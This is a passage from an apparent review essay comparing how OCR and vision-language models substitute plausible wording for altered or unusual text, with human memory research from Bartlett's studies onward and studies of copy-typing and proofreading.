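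The tests covered eight general-purpose models, five models specialised in reading documents, and two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, which recognise characters without a large language model. On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for the traditional programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the specialised models, and by up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose models. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with an increase of at most 0.2 points.

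Most of these added errors were on words that had not been altered. An average English page has 599 words, about 44 of which are scrambled in the altered version. Qwen3.5-4B got 1.3 of those 44 wrong and restored the original word about a quarter of the time, or about once every three pages. On the other 555 words, its errors rose from about 2 a page to about 12. Lee and colleagues suspect a common cause, because models that rewrote more altered words also tended to make more mistakes elsewhere. But they classified only the errors on altered words, so it isn't clear what went wrong on the rest of the page.

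The table shows approximate substitution rates on the scrambled English pages for nine of the systems. Each rate is the product of the two figures before it.

| System | Type | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those restored | Substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | General | 5.5% | 35% | 2.0% |
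| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 1.2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Specialised models are not consistently more faithful than general ones. More than half of LightOnOCR's errors on scrambled words restored the original word, but it made so few errors that its substitution rate was only about 1%. The general models' prompt did not tell them to keep mistakes, so some of their restorations may be reasonable.

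Traditional OCR isn't a general solution either. Tesseract got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages, compared with 5% for Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini's good results may also be limited to English. The alterations raised its word error rate on Korean pages by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, and Lee and colleagues did not report how many of those errors restored the original text.

McKenzie and colleagues found that larger language models often made more corrections when repeating a sentence. Lee and colleagues saw no such steady trend in two families of Qwen models with up to 30 billion parameters. The alterations did the least damage at 2 billion parameters in both families, and the most at 4 billion in one and at 0.8 billion, the smallest size, in the other. These comparisons use total word error rates, so substitution could have followed a different pattern.

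### Which altered words a model restores

How the request is phrased may matter a great deal. In the test with one highlighted word per page, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, about four times its rate when transcribing whole pages. Someone who asks "What is the highlighted word?" could well want the intended word, whereas a request to extract the text suggests copying. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

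In the single-word task, they compared the model's internal processing of each original word with its processing of the altered version. In one early layer, the model attended about twice as much to a scrambled word as to the original, and in a late layer the difference was almost as large. In some middle layers, the model attended slightly less to the scrambled word. Overall, it had not simply overlooked the change.

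They also compared the model's internal states in the two cases, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The states were nearly identical in the first third of the layers and then became less similar. In the last layer, the average similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for words with lookalike letters and 0.32 for random letters. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter with the highest similarity. The model restored about 19% of the words in that quarter. The paper gives this rate as 4.7% because it divides by all the scrambled words.

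Lee and colleagues conclude that a model rewrites a scrambled word when its internal state stays close to the state for the original word. That may be true, but their comparison can't establish it, because they measured the state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. If the model is about to write "standard" for both the original and the scrambled word, the two states will be similar for that reason alone. The similarity may therefore be a sign of the error rather than its cause. An experimenter could test the conclusion by pushing the state for a scrambled word away from the state for the original and checking whether the model then copies the scrambled letters.

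The model also restored short scrambled words more often than long ones. It restored between 7.6% and 10% of those with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. The odds form of Bayes' rule would suggest this pattern, because a short word stays close to the original when scrambled, so the letters on the page are weaker evidence against the original wording.

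In Lee and colleagues' tests, the model sometimes answered with a completely different word from elsewhere on the page. For a scrambled "Leonardo" in an article about disruptive innovation, it answered "innovation". They think the model gave these answers because the alteration left it with nothing to recognise. But it gave an unrelated word for 2.8% of unaltered words, compared with 3.9% of scrambled ones, so in most cases it had probably failed to find the highlighted word.

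A model can also replace an odd word with a likelier one that isn't the original. In a sentence about other issues of "the Speaker", Liang and colleagues changed "Speaker" to "Squeaker" and "repeated" to "rebound", which made no sense there. DeepSeek-OCR read the new words as "Square" and "rebroadcast". Neither error counts towards the substitution rate, because neither restored the original word. The model had also misread "Speaker" in the unaltered sentence, so the odd wording may not be the only cause.

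Liang and colleagues also tested whole pages of random letters. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% on ordinary text to 20% in the coarsest of three modes, and from 98% to 62% in the finest. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, lost only about 5 points and scored 89.5%. A page of random letters has no expected wording to restore, so these drops measure how much the model normally relies on its knowledge of language, not how often it replaces text with something more plausible. In Lee and colleagues' English pages, where only 4% of the words were random, random letters usually did less damage than the other two alterations.

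### Old texts and unusual spellings

People often need exact transcriptions of old books, which contain many spellings a modern reader would not expect. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, tested five vision-language models and two traditional programs on Ancient Greek and Arabic. They printed altered text as clean images and compared the character error rate with the rate on unaltered text. Shuffling the word order added at most 0.6 points to the models' error rates in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. Altering the characters as heavily as the test allowed added 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic. For the traditional programs, the same change added 3 to 6 points in both languages.

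This suggests that the models' expectations about spelling affect transcription much more than their expectations about sentences. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models may simply be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences, which would raise the error rate even if they never replaced a word with a more likely one.

To separate these explanations, they checked how much each token of the output depended on the image. They compared the model's predictions with and without it. A simple version of this measure, which they call image gain, is

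image gain = log P(token | image, text so far) − log P(token | text so far)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing "own" with the image and a 50% chance without it. The gain is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2, so the model would probably have written "own" anyway. If it has a 60% chance of writing "owl" with the image and a 0.01% chance without it, the gain is ln(0.6/0.0001), or about 8.7, so the word must have come from the page.

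On the Greek pages, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared errors in which a model wrote a different real word with errors in which it confused similar characters. For olmOCR, the wrong words had a lower image gain than the character confusions, as one would expect if they came from the model's prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they had a higher gain, so they depended more on the image. In Arabic, the wrong words had a lower gain in all three models that the team could analyse. A plausible wrong word is therefore not proof that the model's prior produced it. Image gain would also be harder to interpret in a test of reasoning, because the "text so far" would include whatever the model had already written about the page. A low gain could then mean that the model was copying a word it had transcribed correctly in its reasoning.

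Models also modernise spelling when told not to. Jürviste and Jakobson (2025), in *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning to transcribe an Estonian-German dictionary from 1732. They told it to reproduce the original spelling, but it changed "tubbakat", an old form of the Estonian word for tobacco, to the modern "tubakat", and the German "papistisch" to "päbstlich", which also means papal. They describe modernisation as the model's most persistent tendency but do not report how often it happened.

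The model also corrected a printer's error, changing "höble-keed" to "höbbe-keed", which means "silver chain". Jürviste and Jakobson praise this as exceptional, which it is for an editor who wants a usable dictionary. But for someone who wants to know what the printer set in 1732, it is the same kind of error as "tubakat" and is harder to find.

### Turning reasoning on

Lee and colleagues ran a test that could have answered the central question directly. They added an instruction to two models' prompts, warning that the document might contain typos and scrambled words and telling the models not to fix them. They then ran the same prompt with thinking enabled, but Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks. Because neither model reasoned, the test can't confirm that these models don't benefit from reasoning when they transcribe, as Lee and colleagues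 take it to do.

The test does show how much results can vary for other reasons. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.66% of words wrong on unaltered pages with thinking disabled and 0.29% with thinking enabled. The difference must come from random variation or some other effect of the setting, so a change of a few tenths of a percentage point in other comparisons may mean very little.

The instruction itself reduced errors on scrambled pages, though by less than the paper's main figures suggest. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it cut the increase in errors caused by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points, but it also raised the error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. The total error rate on scrambled pages therefore fell by about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. Reasoning could still reduce errors if it helps a model follow such an instruction.

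Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled English words, but Lee and colleagues don't report its thinking setting, so the result isn't evidence for or against an effect of longer reasoning. If the model did reason before transcribing, the result would show that a model can reason and still copy odd words faithfully.

Gardella and colleagues ran the open model Qwen 3.6 with and without reasoning on their 175 scanned pages from Uruguay. Reasoning slightly lowered the median character error rate, from 2.01% to 1.72%, and the median word error rate, from 5.54% to 5.01%. But it raised the mean character error rate, which a few very badly transcribed pages can dominate, from 9.19% to 11.17%.

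Three or four pages going from perfect to entirely wrong could change the mean over 175 pages by 2 points, as could a single page on which the model kept writing long after the text had ended. But the mean word error rate fell from 18.58% to 15.12%, so the evidence that reasoning made serious failures worse is weak. Gardella and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between runs.

They also give no count of substitutions in either mode. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for the original spelling, but Qwen 3.6 with reasoning on still corrected "avejas", though it left "permamentes" alone. Reasoning therefore didn't reliably make the model follow the instruction.

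Jürviste and Jakobson ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning because it did better that way in early trials. They suspected that reasoning models over-analyse images, and tested this on a second dictionary, from 1780. They scored the text by similarity, from 0 for no match to 1 for an identical transcription, and scored the markup (the labels for headwords, translations and so on) separately. On average, reasoning improved the markup score by 20.4% and the text score by only 2.9%. For Claude 4 Opus, reasoning improved the markup score by 13% but lowered the text score by 15.4%.

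This fits the idea that reasoning helps more with working out structure than with exact wording. But the reference transcription covered a single page with 86 headwords, and even the best model scored only 0.53 on the text. With scores this low, missing and misplaced entries probably matter far more than altered spellings. Cutting the page into its two columns raised the text score from 0.51 to 0.69, a much larger improvement than reasoning gave. This suggests that models that have trouble reading a crowded page benefit more from a closer view than from longer reasoning.

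### Complex pages and plain ones

*Qianfan-OCR* (2026) shows more clearly when reasoning about structure is worthwhile. It describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu that can either transcribe a page immediately or first list everything on it. The list gives each item's position, its type (such as a heading, table or formula) and, for text, a short summary. The model then transcribes the page with this list in its context.

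On a standard benchmark of varied documents, thinking lowered the overall score slightly, from 93.12 to 92.64. The table score rose by 0.2 points, but text error also rose by about a quarter, from 0.041 to 0.052. The Baidu team sorted the pages by how many kinds of element they contained. Thinking helped on the most varied pages, such as exam papers that mix text, formulas and diagrams. As the team added plainer pages, the advantage shrank and then reversed. Both modes use the same model on the same pages, so this is good evidence that thinking itself made the transcription of plain text worse.

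The reason is less clear. The team suggests that unnecessary analysis of the layout may interfere with reading. The summaries could also contribute, because they put a paraphrase of each passage into the context just before the model has to copy it exactly. Removing only the summaries from the list could test this. The result may not carry over to models that reason freely, because a model that writes only a layout list can't use its reasoning to spell out a doubtful word or note that old spellings should be kept.

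Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, found a similar division between reading and inference. They trained models to begin each answer with a token that switches thinking on or off. Training first rewarded the model for trying both options about equally often, and later for choosing decisively, with more weight on the option that had produced more right answers. An experimenter can set the token by hand to compare the two modes within a single model. For their version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

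| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (mostly reading text) | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 82.6 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| DocVQA (facts in documents) | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 84.7 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| OCR-Reasoning (inference from text) | 31.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |

Thinking greatly improved the answers that required inference and slightly worsened most of those that only required reading. These losses don't appear in every model. In a version built on the older Qwen2.5-VL, thinking raised the OCRBench score from 86.9 to 87.3. Jin and colleagues also found a small average gain, 0.8%, on reading text in images. All of these tests require short answers about ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about whether models substitute more plausible text.

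Here too, comparing separately trained models would have been misleading. The published ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.6 on OCRBench and the reasoning version scored 81.9, a gap of 7.7 points. In the single model that Wang and colleagues trained, turning on thinking lowered the score by only 1.2 points. Much of the larger gap must therefore come from differences in training.

When free to choose, the Qwen2.5 version used thinking on 62% of the OCR-Reasoning questions but 24% of those in ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. The training steered the model to save time by skipping thinking whenever both options did similarly well, so skipping it doesn't mean that thinking would have harmed the answer.

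A model might also use its reasoning to revise a draft without looking at the page again. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested something close to this by having a model correct finished transcriptions without the image. Correction improved the output of four of the seven systems in Greek but worsened the output of six in Arabic. Qwen3-VL-8B's own transcriptions hardly changed in Greek, but their median character error rate rose by 2.4 points in Arabic. A second pass can therefore help or hurt, depending on how well the model's expectations match the text. Correction was a separate step with its own prompt, so revision within a model's reasoning could have a different effect.

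### Illegible text

When part of the text is illegible, a reader has to fill it in with what they expect to be there. For example, if the only blurred number on a photographed ruler is between 3 and 5, anyone would read it as 4 and would almost always be right.

In *Reading the Unreadable*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates such cases from ordinary reading. They showed annotators a small, low-resolution crop of each piece of text. The test has 1,754 items that annotators could read from the crop alone and 709 that they could read only after seeing the surrounding image. For the second group, they used clues such as the same word elsewhere in the picture, a sequence of numbers or a familiar logo.

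The researchers gave three models two prompts. One asked for a list of the visible text, and the other also told the model to infer text from context, patterns or what it already knew. With the second prompt, Google's Gemma 4 found 70.4% of the words that depended on context, up from 45.8%, and 86.7% of the words that people could read without context, up from 78.6%. The other two models also improved on both kinds of words.

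To check that Gemma 4 was using the context, the researchers blacked out everything except the text. Its score on the words that depended on context fell from 70.4% to 29.9%, while its score on other words fell only from 86.7% to 82.6%. In one example, the model could read a blurred "WHEY" only when it could also see a banner with the words "70% better than whey".

These gains may overstate the benefit. The score is the share of true words that appear anywhere in the model's list, and wrong guesses don't lower it. A prompt that encourages guessing would therefore raise the score even if most of the extra words were invented. The researchers also excluded all text that no annotator could read, where Gardella and colleagues saw models invent words. And they changed the prompt rather than the reasoning budget, so the results show that asking a model to infer helps but don't show whether longer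 reasoning does.

The same inference produces a substitution when the source is unusual. Suppose the manufacturer of the ruler had printed a second 5 where the 4 should be, and the sequence favours "4" by 1,000 to 1. If the print is blurred and favours "5" by only 20 to 1, a careful reader will choose "4" at odds of 50 to 1 and be wrong. If the print is clear and favours "5" by 1,000,000 to 1, the reader will correctly choose "5" at odds of 1,000 to 1. Now suppose a model reasons about the sequence until the odds it assigns to "4" from the sequence alone rise tenfold, to 10,000 to 1. It will misread the blurred ruler with even more confidence, but it will still read the clear one correctly, at odds of 100 to 1.

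Misprinted rulers are rare, so on blurred images this kind of reasoning should reduce total errors but raise the substitution rate, which counts only the altered items. The reduction in errors may partly explain why reasoning improved transcription of the typical page in the Uruguayan archive, where many of the scans are badly degraded, though Gardella and colleagues did not report results for clear and damaged text separately.

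A test of transcription should therefore vary the legibility of the text as well as the reasoning budget. The pages that Lee and colleagues altered would be a good starting point, because each could be shown sharp, slightly blurred and badly blurred, with and without its alterations. If longer reasoning raised the substitution rate only on the blurred pages, a sharper scan would solve most of the problem. If it also raised the rate on the sharp pages, the model would be replacing words it could read.

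## How people reconstruct from memory

People also report what they expected in place of what they saw or heard. Psychologists have studied these errors since the 1930s, usually by presenting a story, a room or a list of words and then asking people to recall it. The results are not direct evidence about language models, but they show which details people tend to replace with what they expected, and they have led to a precise account of why relying on expectation is often sensible.

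### Retelling a strange story

In 1932 the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published his experiments with "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and one of them joins a war party in a canoe. During the fighting the warriors think he is wounded, but he feels fine and concludes that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

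Bartlett's students read the story twice and wrote it down from memory after various delays. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* summarises how they changed the order of events, added causes that seemed missing and dropped elements that did not fit their idea of a story. Bartlett mostly reported examples, and several later attempts to replicate parts of his work failed. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed his procedure closely. They tested people after 15 minutes and after a week, then tested those they could reach six months later. People forgot more of the story as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still recalled. After long delays they also added events of their own.

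Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024) classify the changes in more detail in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*. They played the story twice to 114 students and asked them to recall it 12 hours later, encouraging them to use the exact words. Two scorers divided the story into 42 statements and sorted the changes into types, most of which roughly correspond to types of copying error.

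| Change to the story | Example | Nearest copying error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The sound of paddles" becomes "noises" | Omission |
| Modification | Clearly different words, same meaning | Paraphrase |
| Normalisation | The young men go fishing instead of hunting seals | Substitution |
| Inference | One of them gets into the canoe, which the story never states | Invention |
| Incorrect placement | The warriors are ghosts from the beginning | Copying from the wrong place |
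| Importation | The warriors fight with guns | Invention, or substitution if "guns" replaces "arrows" |

Students recalled little of the story's original wording, even though the instructions asked for it. Those who slept between hearing and recalling the story wrote an average of 29.3 statements, of which 3.1 (about 11%) were verbatim or had only a harmless omission. Those who stayed awake wrote an average of 26.4, of which 1.9 (about 7%) were that close to the original.

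Accurate recall and invention could also increase together. Among students who did not practise recalling the story, those who slept gave about 1.6 more accurate statements and about 1.4 more inferences than those who stayed awake. Normalisations, the type of change closest to substitution, did not differ significantly between the groups, but some types were so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

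### How quickly wording fades

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs measured how long people remember the form of a sentence. She played 24 recorded passages to 96 listeners. After each passage they heard one test sentence and said whether it was identical to one in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

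Listeners detected every kind of change well when the test came straight after the original sentence. After 80 more syllables of the passage, perhaps half a minute of speech, they did little better than chance on changes of form but still noticed changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people store the exact form only as long as they need it to understand the sentence.

Her experiment measured how well people remembered wording, and neither version of a sentence had to be more expected than the other. But someone who remembers only the meaning of a sentence must compose new wording when asked to quote it, and will tend to substitute words that come naturally.

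### Absent books and absent words

In 1981 William Brewer and James Treyens left 30 students in an office for 35 seconds, took them to another room and unexpectedly asked them to recall what was in the office. Nine remembered books, although there were none, according to Van Selst's lecture slides, *Memory Distortions* (2013). A Macmillan textbook lists other objects that students wrongly remembered, including a filing cabinet, a telephone and a coffee cup. These memories are inventions, comparable to the words that some models wrote for blank pieces of film. The books would count as a substitution only if a student had seen something else in the same place and remembered it as books.

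Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, produced a similar error with words. They gave people lists of 12 words that were all associated with a missing word. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". When tested immediately, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In a review, Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) note that people falsely recall the missing word about as often as they correctly recall words from the middle of a list.

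The size of the effect depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all designed to produce the error. The strongest misled at least 60% of people, while others misled far fewer.

People can give a false answer without having a false memory. Miller and Wolford (1999) discuss the possibility that people require less evidence for words that fit the list, so they might accept "sleep" on a recognition test without remembering it any better than an unrelated word. The distinction matters for a theory of memory, but either process would put the same wrong word into a transcript.

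*Bartlett revisited* used the same kind of list to compare one person recalling it several times with a chain of people, each given the previous person's version. Recall of the real words held steady when one person repeated the task but fell markedly along the chain. The false words did not fade in the same way, so they made up a growing share of what people passed on. A model that keeps restating its latest version of a text resembles the chain, except that the model can reread the original if it is still in the prompt.

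### Schemas, and memory for gist

Bartlett explained his results with schemas. A schema is a person's organised general knowledge of a kind of thing or event, such as what offices contain. *The Nature and Functions of Schemes* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) describes schemas as higher-level mental structures that help explain how old knowledge interacts with new information. On this account, a schema guides what a person notices and how they interpret it, then fills the gaps when they recall it. The person may be unable to tell what they inferred from what they saw. The students in the office "remembered" books because their idea of a professor's office includes books.

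The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which proposes that people store two traces of an experience in parallel. The verbatim trace holds the surface form, such as the exact words, and the gist trace holds the meaning. The verbatim trace usually fades faster. If the theory is right, Sachs's listeners lost the verbatim trace within half a minute and answered from the gist.

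Fuzzy-trace theory also explains why false memories last. In the research that Koriat and colleagues review, recall of list words such as "awake" declines over time, while recall of the missing word, "sleep", stays high or even increases. This is what should happen if "sleep" comes from the gist of the list and "awake" comes partly from its verbatim trace. A schema theorist could explain the same result by saying that general knowledge does not fade along with the memory of the list. But fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that a good verbatim trace can block a false memory. Someone who clearly remembers "owl" can reject "own", however well it fits, because it is not what they read.

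The two traces loosely resemble the two copying routes that Feucht and colleagues found in language models. Disabling the token-level heads turned exact copies into paraphrases. The traces can fade, but a source's tokens stay unchanged while they are in the prompt, and both routes can keep using them.

### Averaging a memory with a prior

Schemas and gist explain only the direction of a memory error, while Bayesian models also predict its size. Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues proposed in 1991 that a person recalling a quantity, such as a position or a size, combines an inexact memory of it with knowledge of the category. In *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, Hemmer and Steyvers (2009) extended this to knowledge at several levels and proposed that the combination depends on how familiar the object is. Someone recalling the size of an apple could use what they know about apples,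 but for a fruit they had never seen before, they might have to use what they know about fruit in general.

If the sizes in the category and the errors in memory both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × remembered size + (1 − w) × average size

w = variance of sizes / (variance of sizes + variance of memory errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures spread. Suppose apples average 8 cm across with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and errors in a person's memory of an apple's size also have a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then w is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and a person who remembers an apple as 9 cm across should estimate 8.5 cm.

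For an unusually large apple, 11 cm across, the person's memory is right on average, but the estimate averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.5 cm, which is 1.5 cm too small. The random error halves from 1 cm to 0.5 cm, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.6 cm. The table compares this strategy with relying on memory alone.

| Apples | Typical error, memory alone | Typical error, weighted average |
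|---|---|---|
| All apples | 1.0 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Apples of 8 cm | 1.0 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Apples of 11 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.6 cm |

The weighted average reduces the typical error by almost 30% across all apples, but makes it about 60% larger for the 11 cm apple. With these numbers, the prior increases the typical error for apples more than 1.7 cm from the average, which is about one apple in twelve. If memory errors were only 0.1 cm, the prior would make almost no difference, because w would be 0.99 and the estimate for the 11 cm apple would average 10.97 cm.

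Words can't be averaged in this way, because no word is halfway between "owl" and "own". A reader who combines memory and expectation has to choose one word, following the odds form of Bayes' rule. The prior therefore causes an occasional complete replacement instead of a small shift in every answer.

The example also shows that the choice of test items can make a good strategy look bad. If an experiment used only 11 cm apples, people would seem to do better by ignoring what they know about apples. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, argue that we are unlikely to learn much about memory in natural settings from studies that use statistically unrepresentative material. "The War of the Ghosts", the lists around "sleep" and the altered sentences used to test language models are all unrepresentative in this sense. But the unusual items may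 matter most to someone who needs an exact transcript of an old dictionary.

### How much detail people keep

In a 1983 review, Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher argued that people remember complex events in much more detail than schema theory allows. In the version they examined, people select what fits a schema, reduce it to its meaning and reconstruct the rest at recall. Yet people often remember which particular objects were on a desk, which they couldn't work out from a schema for offices. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) adds that Bartlett himself recorded impressively detailed and accurate recall, and that his experiments do not support the conclusion that remembering is inherently unreliable.

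The best counterargument is that schemas can organise details without replacing them, and that a detail which breaks an expectation may attract attention and become easier to remember. In support, Lew and Howe describe findings from stories, room scenes and social stereotypes in which items unrelated to the schema were more memorable and less prone to false recollection. The office experiment seems to conflict with these findings, since Van Selst reports that students tended not to remember objects that were unusual in an office, such as a skull. This may be because a student who thinks through what offices usually contain has nothing to remind them of a skull, even if they would recognise it at once in a photograph.

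Accepting this reply means giving up the strongest form of schema theory, in which people remember little except what the schema supplies. The reply also suggests that readers are more likely to misremember small oddities than glaring ones, because they may never notice the small ones. The model that Lee and colleagues tested on single highlighted words also restored only the subtler alterations, though perhaps for a different reason.

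In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) built a model of memory that keeps both the gist and the surprising details. They used a language model, Mistral 7B, to represent general knowledge. A separate component compressed each of 500 short stories into a single vector, a list of numbers that takes up the space of one token. For each story, the researchers stored the vector and the phrases that the language model predicted worst from it. To recall the story, the language model wrote it out again from the vector and the stored phrases.

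Storing the gist of a story with one or three surprising phrases took much less space than storing the whole story, and gave a more accurate version than the gist alone. In a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the surprising detail was that she took a nap on the way. The language model kept the nap but added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which the original did not mention. The same recollection can therefore contain both accurate details and plausible inventions. The accuracy score measured similarity of meaning, so the result doesn't show how much exact wording survived.

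### When the source is out of reach

In all of these experiments, people recalled the material without being able to see it. A language model copying from its prompt has access to the source for every token it writes, so the evidence in its weighted average should be far more exact than a person's memory. We therefore can't use the students' rate of original wording, 7–11% of statements, to predict how well a model copies text in its prompt.

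The comparison is much closer when the source has left the context, or when a program has replaced it with a summary to save space. The model then has to reconstruct the wording as a person does. The simulation by Spens and Burgess shows what can happen, although they do not claim that language models mirror the brain. In one story, a woman oversleeps on her first day at a new job and arrives an hour late. From the gist alone, the language model wrote that she missed her alarm, had trouble finding the building and got lost. Another story ended while a guitarist was auditioning for a band, and in the reconstructed version the band accepted him.

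The model's additions also depended on its training. Spens and Burgess trained copies of Mistral 7B, each on Wikipedia articles about one subject and then on the original "War of the Ghosts". Given the story's opening words to continue, the copy trained on sport wrote that the men played football, and the copy trained on health wrote that a doctor bandaged a wound. Distortions appeared even when the model always chose the most probable token.

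The reconstructed stories used more common words than the originals, as would be expected if more plausible text had replaced the original text. The same was true of 458 transcripts of people retelling a story they had just heard. Spens and Burgess point out that people may choose familiar words even when they remember the original ones, so this is not necessarily a failure of memory.

Telling a model to reread the source could help if it has been copying its own restatement, but not if a summary has replaced the source. If the source had "doctro" and the summary has "doctor", the model can't recover the misspelling by reasoning.

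## Human copying, proofreading and the effect of more thought

Copy-typing is closer than recalling a folktale to what a model does with the source in its prompt, because a typist usually has the page in view. But the classic typing experiments used ordinary text with no deliberate alterations, so they can't show how often typists replace altered text with more plausible text. Psychologists have better evidence on whether extra thought leads people to reconstruct more, mostly from memory experiments. The effect depends on what people think about and what they can still check.

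### Typing from a page

In *Anticipatory Processing in Transcription Typing*, Salthouse (1985) tested 29 typists with net speeds of 18 to 113 words a minute. They made errors on 0.1% to 4.2% of keystrokes, or about 1 to 53 errors in a passage of 1,262 characters. Salthouse counted all errors together, and many were probably slips of the finger.

He also measured how far ahead of their fingers the typists read. In one test the text vanished, and they kept typing what they were confident they had seen. On average they typed another 13 characters correctly, or two to three words. In another test he varied how much of the upcoming text they could see. Typing slowed noticeably only when fewer than about four characters were visible, though the fastest group needed five or six.

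Typists therefore read further ahead than they need to, and they seem to remember what they have read as whole words. When the text vanished, 87% of the typed passages ended with a complete word. Some others ended with a real but wrong word, such as "murder" for "murdering".

The meaning of the text hardly affected the typists' speed. The median gap between keystrokes was 174 milliseconds for a normal passage and 178 for unrelated words. John (1993), in *A Quantitative Model of Expert Transcription Typing*, cites a review in which Salthouse concluded that typing skill is unrelated to how well typists understand what they have typed. In another experiment she describes, typists also had to press a foot pedal whenever they heard a tone, and the gap rose only from 181 to 185 milliseconds. A skilled typist can evidently copy text with little deliberate thought.

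John's model of typing suggests how a substitution could still occur. The typist perceives a word, retrieves its spelling from memory, and types the letters one by one. If the word is unfamiliar, the typist works with syllables, or with single letters if the syllables are unfamiliar too. This is why random letters are slower to type. John used the model to predict timing, not changes of wording. But if a typist read "doctro" as "doctor", the spelling would come from memory and the copy would be wrong. A typist who noticed that "doctro" wasn't a word would copy it in smaller pieces, more slowly and probably more faithfully.

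Less skilled copyists rely on memory differently, because they keep looking away from the page. When 30 university students copied a text at a keyboard, all but one regularly looked back and forth. Those 29 typed about 17 characters per look when the text was meaningful and about 7 when it was in a language they did not know. People can remember more text at a time when the language is familiar, but this also gives them more opportunity to replace a word between looks.

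### Proofreaders, Moses and the scribes

A proofreader who doesn't have the original can compare a text only with the wording they expect. This works well for misspellings. *Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found spelling errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. Knowing what should come next can therefore make odd text easier to notice.

The evidence on whether people are worse at proofreading their own writing is mixed. In one experiment, people found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others, probably because they knew their own too well. A later eye-tracking study found no clear disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing, but people missed wrong words more often than misspellings. Someone who misses the mistake in "student like" has probably substituted "student life" while reading.

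Readers can also miss a wrong name. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. They did so even after reading the question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. People do notice a name that fits the story less well, such as Nixon. The error resembles that of the reasoning models that solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one.

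More careful reading may reduce this illusion. In 2008 Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz printed the question in either a clear font or one that was hard to read. The mistake was missed by 88% of those who read the clear font and 53% of those who read the other. The experiment was small, and some other reported benefits of hard-to-read print have failed to replicate. As with the altered puzzles, someone who gives the wrong answer might still copy the question correctly.

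Editors of old texts have long assumed that scribes tended to replace rare words with common ones as they copied, so when two manuscripts differ, a traditional rule is to prefer the harder reading. Scribes also adjusted passages to match versions they knew better. In some of the earliest manuscripts of Luke's Gospel, the Lord's Prayer begins with "Father", while many later ones have the longer opening familiar from Matthew.

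The rule of preferring the harder reading can't be used to measure how often scribes made errors, because the original is usually lost, and an editor who uses the rule to reconstruct it can't then count the result as evidence for the rule. Still, the history of scribes suggests that thinking about a text can make a copy less faithful. Some scribes deliberately changed a text because they believed an earlier scribe had made a mistake, and a learned scribe had more reasons to do this than one who copied without understanding.

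### Trying again, and guessing

When people recall something repeatedly without seeing it again, they tend to add errors. In the word-list experiments that Koriat and colleagues review, people who had studied a list once recalled about as many of its words on later attempts as on the first, but they also recalled more words that had not been on the list.

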